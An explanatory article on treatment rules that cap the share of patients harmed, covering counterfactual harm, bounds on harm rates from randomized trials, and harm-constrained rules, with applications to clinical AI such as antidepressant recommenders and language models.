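# Treatment rules that limit harm to individual patients, and what they teach about approving clinical AI

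## What is a treatment rule, and when does it harm a patient?

A treatment rule is a function that takes a patient's recorded characteristics and returns a treatment. Doctors already use simple ones. A woman whose breast tumour carries extra copies of the HER2 gene gets trastuzumab, and a melanoma patient with a BRAF V600 mutation gets vemurafenib. Statisticians also derive more complex ones from trial data. Ma, Hobbs and Stingo (2015), in *Statistical Methods for Establishing Personalized Treatment Rules in Oncology*, describe one for depression. Its developers used data from a randomized trial of 154 patients to predict, from five characteristics, how much better each patient would do on one treatment than on the other. They estimated that following the prediction would give 60% of the patients a clinically meaningful advantage.

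*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) lists several names for treatment rules: individualized treatment rules (ITRs) and optimal treatment regimes in biostatistics, statistical treatment choice in econometrics, and policies in machine learning. Most of the methods seek the rule with the best average outcome. A smaller body of work, much of it since 2022, also studies how many patients end up worse off than they would otherwise have been, and develops rules that cap that number. This matters for AI too, because AI systems now recommend drugs, doses and referrals, and somebody has to decide which of them to allow into clinics.

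### Scoring a rule by its average

In the simplest case, there is one treatment, one alternative, and an outcome that is either good (survival, scored 1) or bad (death, scored 0). Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, but only one of them happens. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) classifies patients by this pair of outcomes. A patient benefits from the treatment if Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1, is harmed by it if Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, and is unaffected if the two outcomes are the same, whether survival or death.

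Nobody can tell which type a given patient is, but a randomized trial does provide rates. Let x stand for a set of recorded characteristics, such as being over 70 with kidney disease. Then μ1(x) is the share of patients with those characteristics who would have a good outcome if all of them got the treatment, and μ0(x) is the share if none of them did. The difference, τ(x) = μ1(x) − μ0(x), is the conditional average treatment effect (CATE).

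The value of a rule is the average outcome if every patient got what the rule assigns. In symbols,

V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X) · τ(X)],

where π(X) is 1 for patients the rule treats and 0 for the rest, and E means the average over all patients. Each treated patient adds τ(x) to the total, so the rule with the highest value treats everyone whose τ(x) is positive and nobody else. This is the standard rule.

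In a hypothetical example, half the patients are in group A, where the treatment raises survival from 50% to 70%. The other half are in group B, where it lowers survival from 80% to 75%. Overall survival is 65% if nobody is treated, 72.5% if everybody is treated, and 75% if only group A is treated. A cautious developer may set a minimum benefit above zero. Ma and colleagues suggest requiring a rise of at least 0.1 in the response rate before switching patients to a drug whose long-term safety is still unknown.

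### What the average leaves out

The conditional average effect, τ(x), is the benefit rate minus the harm rate. The benefit rate is the share of patients who gain from the treatment, and the harm rate is the share who are harmed by it. Very different pairs of rates can give the same τ(x).

*Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) gives an example with two groups of patients. In the first, a drug helps 80% and harms 20%. In the second, it helps 60% and has no effect on the other 40%. τ is 0.6 in both groups, so the standard rule treats both, even though one in five patients in the first group would have been better off without the drug, compared with none in the second.

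The two groups can match on more than τ. In the 80/20 group, 20% of patients do well without the drug and 80% do well with it. If half of the unaffected patients in the 60/0 group would do well regardless and half would do badly regardless, that group has the same rates, and a trial would produce the same figures for both. Much of the work therefore relies on a worst-case harm rate, the largest harm rate consistent with the outcome rates in each trial arm.

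Wu and colleagues still aim for a high average outcome, but they add a limit, λ, on the harm rate a rule may cause. They calculate this rate over the whole population, including patients the rule leaves untreated. With λ = 0.05, a rule may harm at most 5% of the population. A rule that treats 10% of patients and harms 20% of those it treats has a harm rate of only 2%, so the rate can be low even when the few patients who get the drug face a high risk.

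When outcomes are measured on a scale, such as a pain score, counting harmed patients doesn't show how much they lost. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints*, Chaoge, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure the average loss, counting patients who lose nothing as zero. They also go further than Wu's example. They think high-stakes fields should clearly prefer a treatment that helps 40% of patients and harms nobody to one that helps 70% and harms 20%, even though the harmless treatment has a lower average effect (0.4 against 0.5). Other statisticians dispute this preference.

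### Three meanings of harm

The harm in these examples is counterfactual harm, which means that a patient's outcome is worse under the new choice than it would have been under the old one. For example, a man with a severe infection is harmed in this sense if he takes a new drug and dies but would have lived without it. No one can ever confirm that he was harmed, because no one can observe what would have happened to him without the drug.

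Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, compare this notion with another, which they call interventionist harm. It compares the expected utility of each option, meaning the average score for how good the outcomes are, among patients who share the characteristics relevant to the decision. Take a woman from group B above, where treatment lowers survival from 80% to 75%. With survival as the score, a doctor who treats her does her interventionist harm even if she survives. A trial can establish this because only the averages in each arm are needed. But whether the treatment counts as harm depends on what doctors know about patients like her. If they could not tell group A from group B, they would have to use the overall survival rates, 72.5% with treatment and 65% without, and the same prescription would count as good care.

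An adverse event is a bad outcome recorded without comparing it to what would have happened otherwise. Wu and colleagues use the example of Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In a trial of 1,690 patients, the death rate within 28 days was about six percentage points lower with Xigris than the control group's 31%, while a separate analysis linked the drug to a 1.5% increase in serious bleeding. A patient might take Xigris, bleed badly, and recover from sepsis that would otherwise have killed her. The bleeding is an adverse event, but judged by survival, she suffered no counterfactual harm.

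A safety requirement can cap adverse events, which hospitals can count, or the harm rate, which they can only bound, or estimate with further assumptions. But a cap on the harm rate covers patients who die of the disease being treated, whose deaths no one would report as side effects.

### Harm compared with what?

Counterfactual harm is always measured against a baseline, the care used to judge whether a patient is worse off. Reversing the baseline switches which patients are helped and which are harmed. For example, if patients in the 80/20 group currently get no drug, giving it to them harms 20%, but if they currently get the drug, taking it away harms 80%.

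Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. A kill-or-cure drug cures 80% and kills 20%, so the recovery rate is 80% on either drug. Compared with no treatment, the mild drug harms nobody, since any patient who dies on it would have died anyway. The kill-or-cure drug harms 10%, because half of the patients it kills would have survived untreated. Suppose guidelines require the mild drug and a doctor neglects to give it. The neglect harms nobody if the comparison is with no treatment, but if the comparison is with the guideline, it harms the 30% of patients the drug would have saved. In their view, a bystander with no duty of care who also fails to treat the patient has failed to help him but has not harmed him.

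On the same figures, if a hospital replaced the mild drug with the kill-or-cure drug, its recovery rate would not change. But the switch would harm between 10% and 20% of its patients, compared with the mild drug, and help just as many.

Researchers do not agree on the baseline for measuring harm. Wu and colleagues measure harm against no treatment. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) in effect does the same when it reads "do no harm" to mean that causing the death of a patient who would have lived untreated is worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved a life. Scauda and colleagues call harm "inherently relative" and measure it against the policy already in use. That fits clinical practice better, since few patients with a serious illness now go untreated. Below, the baseline is current care, meaning what patients receive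 now, unless a source uses another.

With three or more options the choice matters even more. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent a tuberculosis case to show how much:

| Option | What happens to patients |
|---|---|
| No treatment | One-sixth die within a year; five-sixths keep a latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | Half recover, with side effects; half develop extensively drug-resistant disease |
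| Weak antibiotics | One-sixth recover without side effects; five-sixths develop disease resistant to the weak drugs |

The outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensive resistance, lesser resistance, latent infection and a cure without side effects. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients and help the rest. Compared with no treatment, they harm between two-thirds and five-sixths. If each step up the ranking counts as one point, strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics and no treatment all have the same average score, so by the interventionist definition none of them harms anybody. The numbers are contrived, but a regulator who approved the weak antibiotics after comparing them with strong ones would have reason to reject them after comparing them with no treatment.

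Current care can also mean either a guideline, which is itself a treatment rule, or the particular clinician's plan. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, call the latter the natural treatment value, meaning the treatment the patient would have received had no rule intervened. Clinicians see and hear things that no dataset records, so even a rule learned from a perfect trial can do worse than they do. Suppose the guideline calls for drug A, but the doctor notices that the patient is unsteady on his feet and plans to give drug B. An AI system then recommends A, and the doctor follows the recommendation. The system has changed nothing relative to the guideline, but it has changed the treatment the doctor planned. If the patient falls and breaks a hip that he would not have broken on B, the system has harmed him compared with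 that plan.

### When the rule is an AI system

An AI system that recommends treatment fits the definition, however complex it is internally. PETRUSHKA, a tool that the University of Oxford (2026) developed to help choose an antidepressant, uses clinical and demographic information and the patient's preferences about side effects. According to the ISRCTN registry, the comparison group in its trial got standard care, meaning the clinician's own decision. The inputs are x, the suggested antidepressant is the treatment, and standard care is the baseline. If a system sets doses, the rule returns a dose instead of the name of a drug. Richens and colleagues apply their definition of harm to this problem and find that doses chosen for the best average effect can do needless harm.

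A diagnostic system becomes a treatment rule once a fixed action follows from its output. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports on a system that photographs the retina and grades diabetic eye disease with no human overseeing the diagnosis. In effect, the system assigns each patient one of two courses of care. Patients above a set grade need to see an eye specialist, while those at the lowest grades with no swelling of the central retina are retested in 12 months.

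Most clinical AI leaves the final decision to a clinician, so the software is only part of the treatment rule. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model this with a recommendation that depends on x and a decision that depends on both the recommendation and the clinician's private information. They split the average outcome into two parts: the outcome if clinicians always followed the algorithm, and the gain or loss from the cases where they deviate. A doctor may reject a bad recommendation or a good one. They cite a review of 53 articles that measured people alone, algorithms alone and the two together, in which the combination performed best in only 16. An algorithm's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to its effect on patients.

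They assume in their model that a recommendation can only move the clinician's decision towards what the AI recommends. An AI that agrees with the clinician's plan then changes nothing, so harm is possible only in a discordant case, where the AI's recommendation differs from what the clinician would have done unaided. If an AI disagrees with the plan for 100 out of 1,000 patients, and the clinician gives way in 60 of those cases, the advice can harm at most 6% of all the patients. The assumption may fail, for instance if a clinician who sees the AI agree stops looking for reasons to reconsider.

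The definition is harder to apply to language models, because they have no fixed list of inputs. Anything in the prompt may count as part of x, including details that no one thinks of as patient characteristics. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models 19 psychiatric cases, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. One case was binge-eating disorder, for which lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the US. When asked an open question, the models mentioned the drug in 92% of responses to clinicians, 36% to relatives and 18% to patients. When asked about medication, they mentioned it in 91%, 83% and 79%. The clinician's version also named the diagnosis and used chart shorthand, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of who was asking from the effect of how the case was described. Either explanation poses the same difficulty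 for defining a treatment rule, because the same illness led to different advice.

The tone of a patient's message can by itself change a model's advice. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) changed only the patient's gender or the style of the message, and found that the advice of four models, including GPT-4, shifted more than the judgement of human readers. Those models are now old and the readers were medical students, so the result is limited evidence about today's systems or experienced doctors.

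A language model's output is also loosely specified. The responses that Flathers and colleagues collected name about fourteen interventions each on average, many with conditions attached, such as adding a second drug only if the first partly works, so somebody still has to turn the text into a prescription. The same prompt can also draw different answers on different days, which the mathematics can handle by letting a rule assign treatments with probabilities. A change in the model itself is harder to handle. A language model has a definite harm rate only once an evaluator fixes the version, the instructions it runs under and the form in which it receives patient information. Only five of the 41 models came with a dated snapshot that the researchers could pin. The others ran under names or version labels, and developers can change the model behind some of those without notice.

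## Can a trial show how many patients a treatment harms?

A randomized trial can put upper and lower bounds on the harm rate, but it can almost never measure the rate exactly. Because treatment is assigned at random, each arm shows how often patients in general would survive on that option. But the harm rate depends on what would happen to each patient under both options, and the trial records only one of those outcomes.

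Suppose that 65% of patients in a large trial survive without a new drug and 75% survive with it. The drug may have saved 10% of patients and killed none, or it may have saved 35% and killed 25%. Either would produce the same trial results, as would anything in between. Enrolling more patients would give more precise estimates of the two survival rates, but it would not show how many patients the drug killed.

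A crossover study gives each patient both treatments in turn, so it can sometimes show the same patient's outcome under each. According to *Methodological concerns about “concordance-statistic for benefit” as a measure of discrimination*, this works only in narrow contexts and under strong assumptions. For example, the illness has to return to its starting point before the second treatment begins, so the design cannot be used when the outcome is death.

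### Deriving the range

With a yes/no outcome such as survival, there are four types of patient: those the treatment saves, those it kills, those who survive either way, and those who die either way. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* that there are only three equations for the four unknown shares. Each of the trial's two arms supplies one equation, and the third is that the shares add up to 100%.

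One unknown therefore stays free. Call it h, the harm rate. The patients who would survive untreated, μ0, are those the drug kills plus those who survive either way, so the second group makes up μ0 − h. The same reasoning gives the other two shares:

- survive either way: μ0 − h
- saved by the drug: μ1 − μ0 + h
- killed by the drug: h
- die either way: 1 − μ1 − h

None of these can be negative, which means that

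max(0, μ0 − μ1) ≤ h ≤ min(μ0, 1 − μ1).

The drug cannot kill more patients than would have survived without it, or more than die while taking it. In the example these figures are 65% and 25%, so the upper limit on the harm rate is 25%. The lower limit is zero because survival is higher with the drug. The table shows both limits and the case in which a patient's outcomes with and without the drug are statistically independent.

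| Type of patient | Lowest harm | Independent outcomes | Highest harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 65% | 48.75% | 40% |
| Saved by the drug | 10% | 26.25% | 35% |
| Killed by the drug | 0% | 16.25% | 25% |
| Die either way | 25% | 8.75% | 0% |

Every column matches the trial. In each one, the benefit rate is 10 points above the harm rate, so the benefit rate lies between 10% and 35%. If the drug is already current care, a hospital that withdraws it would harm that same 10% to 35% of patients.

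The inequality behind these limits comes from the mathematician Maurice Fréchet's work in 1935. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, credit Gadbury and colleagues with first applying it to the harm rate in randomized trials, in 2004. The limits are sharp, meaning that the two survival rates alone cannot rule out any harm rate between the limits. But a harm rate at the upper limit of 25% requires that every patient who died on the drug would have lived without it, and in most serious diseases some of those patients would have died either way. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the upper limit overly conservative in most applications.

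Kallus proves that the range narrows to a single value only when, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, everyone in one of the arms has the same outcome. For example, if an infection kills every untreated patient, a drug cannot kill anyone who would have survived without it, so the harm rate is zero.

### Narrowing the range with patient characteristics

Suppose half the patients in the example are at low risk and half at high risk. The drug raises survival from 95% to 98% in the low-risk half and from 35% to 52% in the high-risk half, so the overall rates are still 65% and 75%. In the low-risk half the drug can harm at most 2% of patients, since only 2% die on it. In the high-risk half it can harm at most 35%, since only 35% would have survived without it. Averaging the two limits gives 18.5% for all patients, down from 25% when each patient's risk is unknown.

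A different split can raise the lower limit instead. Suppose survival falls from 90% to 80% among men and rises from 40% to 70% among women, again with half the patients in each group. The drug must harm at least 10% of the men, and so at least 5% of all patients. The upper limits are 20% for men and 30% for women, which average 25%, the same as without the split.

The lower limit rises when a split separates patients whose chance of survival the drug lowers from those whose chance it raises. The upper limit falls when a split separates patients who are more likely to die on the drug than to survive without it from those for whom the reverse is true. Liang and Wu prove that applying both splits, which makes at most four groups, gives the narrowest range that the recorded characteristics allow. Splitting further never widens the range.

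Nobody knows in advance which of the four groups a patient belongs to, so an analyst has to estimate it from other data or from a part of the trial set aside for this. Splitting a limited sample into too many groups also makes the results look more precise than they are. If each group contained one treated and one untreated patient, every survival rate would be 0% or 100%, and the estimated range would shrink to a single meaningless number.

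The better the characteristics predict outcomes, the more the range can narrow. Within each group, its width equals the smallest of the survival and death rates with and without the drug. The width is 2% in the low-risk half, because nearly everyone on the drug survives. In the high-risk half it is 35%, and only better predictors of who will live could reduce it.

### Kallus's estimates

In 2013 Zhang and colleagues extended the limits to account for patient characteristics. Kallus generalized them to cover a change from any treatment rule to any other. Only patients whose treatment changes count towards the harm. The limits above apply to patients the new rule starts treating, and the same limits with the two arms swapped apply to those it stops treating. Averaging over all patients gives the range for the whole change. *Supplementary Materials for What's the Harm?* proves that the range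 is sharp by constructing, for each end, a set of paired outcomes that matches everything in the data.

The limits are hard to estimate when patients are described by dozens of characteristics, because survival rates for each kind of patient then have to come from a statistical model, and the model's errors carry over into the limits. Kallus reduces this problem by using models mainly to sort patients. For the upper limit, a model sorts patients into two groups by predicting whether their chance of surviving without treatment is lower than their chance of dying with it. The estimate then uses the trial's observed survival rate among untreated patients in the group where survival without treatment is predicted to be lower, and the observed death rate among treated patients in the other group. The models that sort a patient are trained only on other patients' data, and the spread of the results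 gives a confidence interval.

If the model sorts patients badly, the estimated upper limit will be too high rather than too low, apart from sampling error. In the example, an analyst who wrongly used deaths on the drug for the high-risk half would get 48% there instead of 35%. The overall upper limit would again be 25%, which is too cautious but still valid. Similarly, bad sorting makes the lower limit too low. In a randomized trial, researchers know each patient's chance of getting the treatment, so both limits remain valid even if the models of the outcome are wrong.

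Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling, and recorded whether they had a job within six months. On average, public counselling did slightly better than private, so a government might reasonably switch to it. The lower limit on the harm from that switch was zero when calculated without the job seekers' characteristics. When the calculation included those characteristics, the lower limit and its whole confidence interval were above zero. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Each of these changes would therefore have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work.

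The ranges remained wide, however. Kallus plots lower limits below 8% and upper limits of roughly 20% to 28%, and he describes the characteristics as "somewhat uninformative". A policymaker would learn that the switch harms somebody, but not whether it harms one in fifty people or one in five.

The proof of harm is also less novel than it looks. As Kallus notes, the lower limit equals the average loss among the people whose characteristics predict that they will do worse, which researchers already look for in ordinary subgroup analyses. If the government kept those people in private counselling, the lower limit would return to zero. It is zero for any rule that gives a treatment only to groups it helps on average, compared with treating nobody. Wu and colleagues conclude that the lower limit then provides no information about harm, which leaves only the worst case to work with.

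### Assumptions about how outcomes pair up

Researchers can get a narrower range than the data alone allow only by assuming something about the pairing. The boldest assumption, called monotonicity, is that the treatment harms nobody. The harm rate is then zero, and the benefit rate equals the average effect. Trial data can refute this assumption by showing that some group does worse with the treatment, but they cannot confirm it. It is also a poor starting point for estimating how much harm a drug does, because it presupposes the answer.

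In 2013, Shen and colleagues and, separately, Zhang and colleagues assumed that a patient's two outcomes are independent given the recorded characteristics. The harm rate among patients with characteristics x is then μ0(x) × (1 − μ1(x)). With no recorded characteristics, the harm rate in the example is 65% × 25% = 16.25%. If each patient's risk group is recorded, the same assumption gives 1.9% in the low-risk half and 16.8% in the high-risk half, or 9.35% overall. The estimate depends heavily on which characteristics the trial recorded.

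Assuming independence can make a harmless treatment look harmful. Suppose half of all patients survive whether or not they take an inert pill. The pill's harm rate is zero, but independence implies that it kills 25% of patients and saves another 25%. Recording more patient characteristics shrinks this error, but the error disappears only when those characteristics predict survival perfectly. *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* (Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander, 2025) states that independence given the recorded characteristics cannot be verified and is unlikely to hold in general.

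A weaker assumption is that the two outcomes are positively correlated. Wu and colleagues find this plausible in medicine because a patient's underlying health, much of which no trial records, affects the outcome on either treatment. If ρ is the correlation among patients with the same characteristics, their harm rate is

h = μ0(1 − μ1) − ρ √[μ0(1 − μ0) μ1(1 − μ1)].

With the figures from the example and no recorded characteristics, the square root is 0.2065, so a correlation of 0.1 gives a harm rate of 16.25% − 2.07%, or about 14.2%. Assuming only that ρ is not negative lowers the upper limit from 25% to 16.25%. If the analyst also knows each patient's risk group, the limit drops to 9.35%. Much of the worst case therefore depends on the patients who would do well without the drug being the most likely to do badly on it. This could happen with a toxic drug that works only on aggressive tumours,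 which might save patients who would otherwise die and kill some whose slow-growing tumours posed little danger.

Experts may also be willing to set an upper limit on the correlation. If they believe ρ is between 0 and 0.3, the harm rate in the example must be between 10.1% and 16.25%. The drug would then kill at least one patient in ten, even though it raises survival overall. That conclusion depends on how good the experts' reason is for ruling out a correlation above 0.3, because the trial data are consistent with any value from −0.42 to 0.79.

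The odds ratio is another way to describe the pairing. It compares the odds of surviving on the drug between patients who would have survived without it and patients who would not. A ratio of 1 means independence. For any other ratio ψ, the share who survive either way is

s = [1 + (μ0 + μ1)(ψ − 1) − √D] / [2(ψ − 1)],

where D = ψ²(μ0 − μ1)² + 2ψ[μ0(1 − μ0) + μ1(1 − μ1)] + (μ0 + μ1 − 1)², and the harm rate is μ0 − s. In the example, an odds ratio of 3 gives a harm rate of 11.4%, and a ratio of 10 gives 6.5%.

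An advantage of the odds ratio is that any positive value is compatible with any pair of survival rates, as long as all four types of patient exist. Ciocănea-Teodorescu and colleagues show that this advantage can disappear once patient characteristics are taken into account. Suppose that half the patients in the example always survive, with or without the drug, and that in the other half survival rises from 30% to 50%. The overall rates are still 65% and 75%, but the drug can now harm at most 15% of patients. Independence across the whole population would require 16.25%, so the data rule it out, but they could not rule out independence within each half.

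Ciocănea-Teodorescu and colleagues use a single number for the overall departure from independence given the recorded characteristics, so they don't have to choose a separate odds ratio for every kind of patient. They applied it to a trial of 577 women in the UK, Uganda and Pakistan whose placenta had not come out within 30 minutes of birth. The women got an injection of either oxytocin or saline, and the outcome was whether a doctor had to remove the placenta by hand. The trial found no effect on average, but the benefit rate could still have been anything from 0 to 38.2%, or from 0 to 35.7% after taking account of age, country and other characteristics. The harm rate must have been close to the benefit rate, because the average effect was close to zero.

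They then assumed that, among otherwise similar women who got saline, the chance of avoiding manual removal on oxytocin would differ by at most 20 percentage points between those who needed it and those who did not. They made a matching assumption about the women who got oxytocin. Together, these assumptions narrowed the benefit rate to between about 10% and 35%. They thought this might justify looking for subgroups that benefit. They call the 20-point limit conservative, but it rules out the simplest explanation of the trial, which is that oxytocin does nothing. In that case, every woman would have the same outcome on either injection, and the difference between the groups would be 100 points. The finding that at least 10% of women may benefit therefore comes from the assumptions and not from the trial.

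Other researchers have used more data to tighten the limits on how many patients a treatment could harm. Yin and colleagues used a second outcome, and Mueller and Pearl combined a trial with records of what happens when patients choose their own treatment.

### Outcomes measured on a scale

An average can hide much more harm when the outcome is measured on a scale than when it is yes or no. Suppose 100 patients have well-being scores from 1 to 100, one patient at each score, and the set of scores is the same with and without a treatment. The treatment may have no effect, or it may lower 99 patients' scores by one point each and raise the lowest patient's score from 1 to 100. The harm rate can therefore be anything from 0 to 99%. If the outcome were recorded only as good (above 50) or bad (50 or below), the range would be 0 to 50%.

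Kallus's general formula takes the share of treated patients who score below y and subtracts the share of untreated patients who score y or lower, for every score y. The largest value of this difference is the lower limit on the harm rate, and the smallest value plus 1 is the upper limit. An analyst who uses patient characteristics has to find the right y for each kind of patient. A poor choice of y still gives valid limits, but wider ones.

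Ignoring small losses does not narrow the range much. If only a loss of more than ten points counts as harm, the treatment could still harm 89 of the 100 patients, with each losing 11 points while the 11 lowest-scoring patients gain 89 points each. A yes/no cutoff narrows the range further but ignores any loss that doesn't cross it, so a patient who falls from 95 to 55 does not count as harmed.

Extreme reshuffling of this kind is rarely plausible, and Frandsen and Lefgren (2018) rule it out by assuming that people who would do better under one option also tend to do better under the other. Unlike independence given the recorded characteristics, this assumption has consequences that researchers can check against data. Frandsen and Lefgren used it to study a network of American charter schools and found that attending one raised the maths achievement of a substantial majority of pupils, especially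 those who would have done poorly in an ordinary classroom. Passing such a check does not prove the assumption, because no one can observe how the same pupil would score in both kinds of school.

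## How is a rule built that keeps harm below a limit?

A harm-limited rule has the best average outcome of all the rules whose harm rate is at most λ. According to Scauda and colleagues, Haoxuan Li and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 for a choice between two treatments. Wu and colleagues, whose 2025 paper contains the 80/20 example, derive a formula for the best rule when outcomes are either good or bad.

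### Gain per unit of harm

If the standard rule already keeps harm within λ, the limit changes nothing. Otherwise the rule has to withhold the treatment from some patients who would gain from it on average. Choosing them is like packing a bag with a weight limit, where it is best to start with whatever is worth most per kilo. The worth of treating a certain kind of patient is the average gain, τ(x). The weight is h(x), the harm rate among patients with characteristics x. The best rule therefore treats patients in order of τ(x) ÷ h(x), and stops when the harm rate for the whole population reaches λ. If β is the ratio at which it stops, the rule is

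treat if τ(x) − β · h(x) > 0.

Wu and colleagues call β the risk-aversion factor. Because τ(x) is the benefit rate minus the harm rate, the formula selects patients whose benefit rate is more than 1 + β times their harm rate. With β = 0, this is the standard rule. With β = 2, the treatment has to help more than three patients for each one it harms. The 80/20 group, where it helps four for each one it harms, gets the treatment as long as β is below 3, and the 60/0 group, where it harms no one, gets it whatever β is.

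A stricter limit means a higher β. At the margin, lowering λ by one percentage point lowers the average outcome by β percentage points. A hospital that sets λ implicitly decides how many benefits would justify one harm, without having to state the number.

To learn the rule from data, Wu and colleagues predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. Like Kallus, they use models fitted only to other patients' data. They calculate τ(x) and h(x) from the predictions, then try a range of values for β and keep the one at which the predicted harm rate equals λ.

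The learned rule provably approaches the best one as the data grow. The shortfall, measured by the average of τ(x) − β · h(x) among treated patients, shrinks roughly with the square of the models' errors. This is because small errors mostly change the decision for patients near the cutoff, for whom it matters least. The proof does not guarantee that a rule learned from a trial of a given size will keep harm within λ, and it assumes that h(x) can be estimated.

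But a trial only puts bounds on h(x). Wu and colleagues therefore offer several versions of the rule, which differ in what they use for h(x):

- The independence version uses μ0(x) × (1 − μ1(x)), the harm rate if a patient's two outcomes are independent.
- The pessimistic version uses the worst-case harm rate, the smaller of μ0(x) and 1 − μ1(x).
- The conservative version also uses the worst-case rate, but replaces the highest values with a cap.
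- The expert-knowledge version uses the highest harm rate that is possible if the correlation between the two outcomes is at least some minimum set by experts.

### An example where the assumption decides

Suppose a disease has mild, moderate and severe forms, each affecting a third of patients. A drug raises survival in all three groups, and the harm limit is 8%.

| Form of disease | Survival without and with the drug | Harm rate if outcomes are independent | Worst-case harm rate | Gain ÷ worst-case harm |
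|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90%, 98% | 1.8% | 2% | 4 |
| Moderate | 50%, 80% | 10% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Severe | 20%, 40% | 12% | 20% | 1 |

If the outcomes are independent, giving everyone the drug harms 7.9% of patients. That is just within the limit, so the rule assigns the drug to everyone, and overall survival rises from 53.3% to 72.7%.

In the worst case, giving everyone the drug would harm 14%. The pessimistic rule starts with the mild cases and then adds the moderate ones, which brings the harm rate to 7.3%. The rest of the limit covers only a tenth of the severe cases, whom the hospital would have to choose by lottery. With the lottery, overall survival is 66.7%. Scauda and colleagues allow this lottery, but Wu and colleagues' formula treats all patients with the same characteristics alike, so it would leave out every severe case.

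So 30% of patients go without a drug that would double their chance of survival, and six more patients in every hundred die than if everyone had received it. The two cases differ only in an untestable assumption about how a patient's outcomes with and without the drug are correlated. Even with a slight negative correlation of −0.1, the rule could treat only about 72% of the severe cases.

In effect, the pessimistic rule ranks patients by relative improvement, which is the factor by which the drug multiplies the survival rate or divides the death rate, whichever is larger. This factor is the last column of the table plus 1. The death rate falls from 10% to 2% among mild cases, a factor of 5, and from 50% to 20% among moderate cases, a factor of 2.5. Among severe cases, survival doubles. The mild cases therefore come first, even though the drug saves only 8 in 100 of them, compared with 20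 in 100 severe cases.

### The conservative version's guarantee

Wu and colleagues offer the conservative version as a less cautious alternative to the pessimistic one. It caps the worst-case rates at a high percentile, such as the 90th, and treats any patient's rate above the cap as equal to the cap. They state that if the capped rates meet the limit, the true harm rate is below λ with a probability of at least 90%.

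The conservative version can be less cautious than the independence version. Suppose that a drug raises survival from 90% to 96% for nine-tenths of patients, and from 50% to 51% for the rest. The worst-case harm rates are 4% and 49%. The 90th percentile is 4%, so the conservative version counts both groups at 4% and, with a limit of 5%, treats everyone. But the drug could harm up to 8.5% of patients. Even if outcomes with and without the drug were independent, it would harm 5.7%, which is also above the limit.

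The mistake is to treat a share of patients as a probability. The worst-case rate is no higher than the cap for 90% of patients, but the population's harm rate is a single number that includes the other 10%, for whom the drug may be most dangerous. In this example, the drug raises their survival by one percentage point but might kill almost half of them. The pessimistic version would treat fewer than a third of these patients.

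### Tests on simulated and real patients

In a simulation, researchers can generate both outcomes for every patient and count how many a rule harms. Wu and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients with three characteristics each, repeated this 1,000 times, and set the limit at 5%. The standard rule harmed about 15% of patients, with an average outcome of 0.56. The harm-limited rules harmed about 5%, with an average outcome of about 0.52.

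They describe the loss as minor, but it is large compared with the gain from treatment. In their set-up, the average outcome would be 0.50 if nobody were treated, so the standard rule gains six percentage points and the harm-limited rules gain about two. For every 1,000 patients, the limit spares about 100 from harm and deprives about 140 of a benefit.

In the simulation, the expert-knowledge version assumed a correlation of at least 0.1 between the outcomes. When the experts were wrong and the outcomes were independent, its harm rate was slightly above the limit. When the outcomes were positively correlated, it had the best average outcome of the harm-limited rules and kept harm below 5%.

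The conservative version stayed near or below the limit throughout, but the simulations were not a hard test of its guarantee. When the outcomes are independent, no simulated patient has a worst-case harm rate above about 46%, and the cap is about 43%. Capping therefore makes little difference, unlike in the example above, where it cuts 49% to 4%.

Wu and colleagues then applied the rules to records of 5,735 intensive-care patients in the US. Doctors had given 2,184 of them (38%) a right heart catheter, a measuring tube threaded into the artery that leads to the lungs. The outcome was survival for 30 days. Patients were not randomly assigned to get the catheter, so the analysis assumes that the 50 recorded characteristics account for every difference between the two groups that affects survival.

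Under the standard rule, 75% of patients would get the catheter. With a 5% limit on harm, 38–40% would get it under the pessimistic and conservative versions, about the same share as the doctors treated with one. But they would be different patients, with higher predicted survival and lower estimated harm. The estimated harm rate of the doctors' own choices was between 5.5% and 7.9%, depending on the assumption about how outcomes pair up. With a 2% limit, far fewer patients would get the catheter under the pessimistic and conservative versions.

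There are two reasons for caution about these results. Wu and colleagues used predictions from the same kind of regression model to choose patients and to score the results, so an error in the model could make a rule look better than it is. Another analysis of the same patients suggests the catheter helps far fewer of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that it raised 30-day mortality by 4.5 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 1.2 points. For 75% of patients to gain despite that average, the catheter would have to lower survival among the other 25% by more than 18 points on average.

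That is possible, but more likely the two teams' models differ on which patients the catheter helps, and a harm limit cannot correct a wrong estimate of τ(x). Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more flexible model and corrected its predictions with the observed outcomes. They estimated that a simple version of the standard rule would harm at most about 6% of patients, while Wu and colleagues found that the harm from their version was well over the 5% limit.

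### Penalties instead of limits

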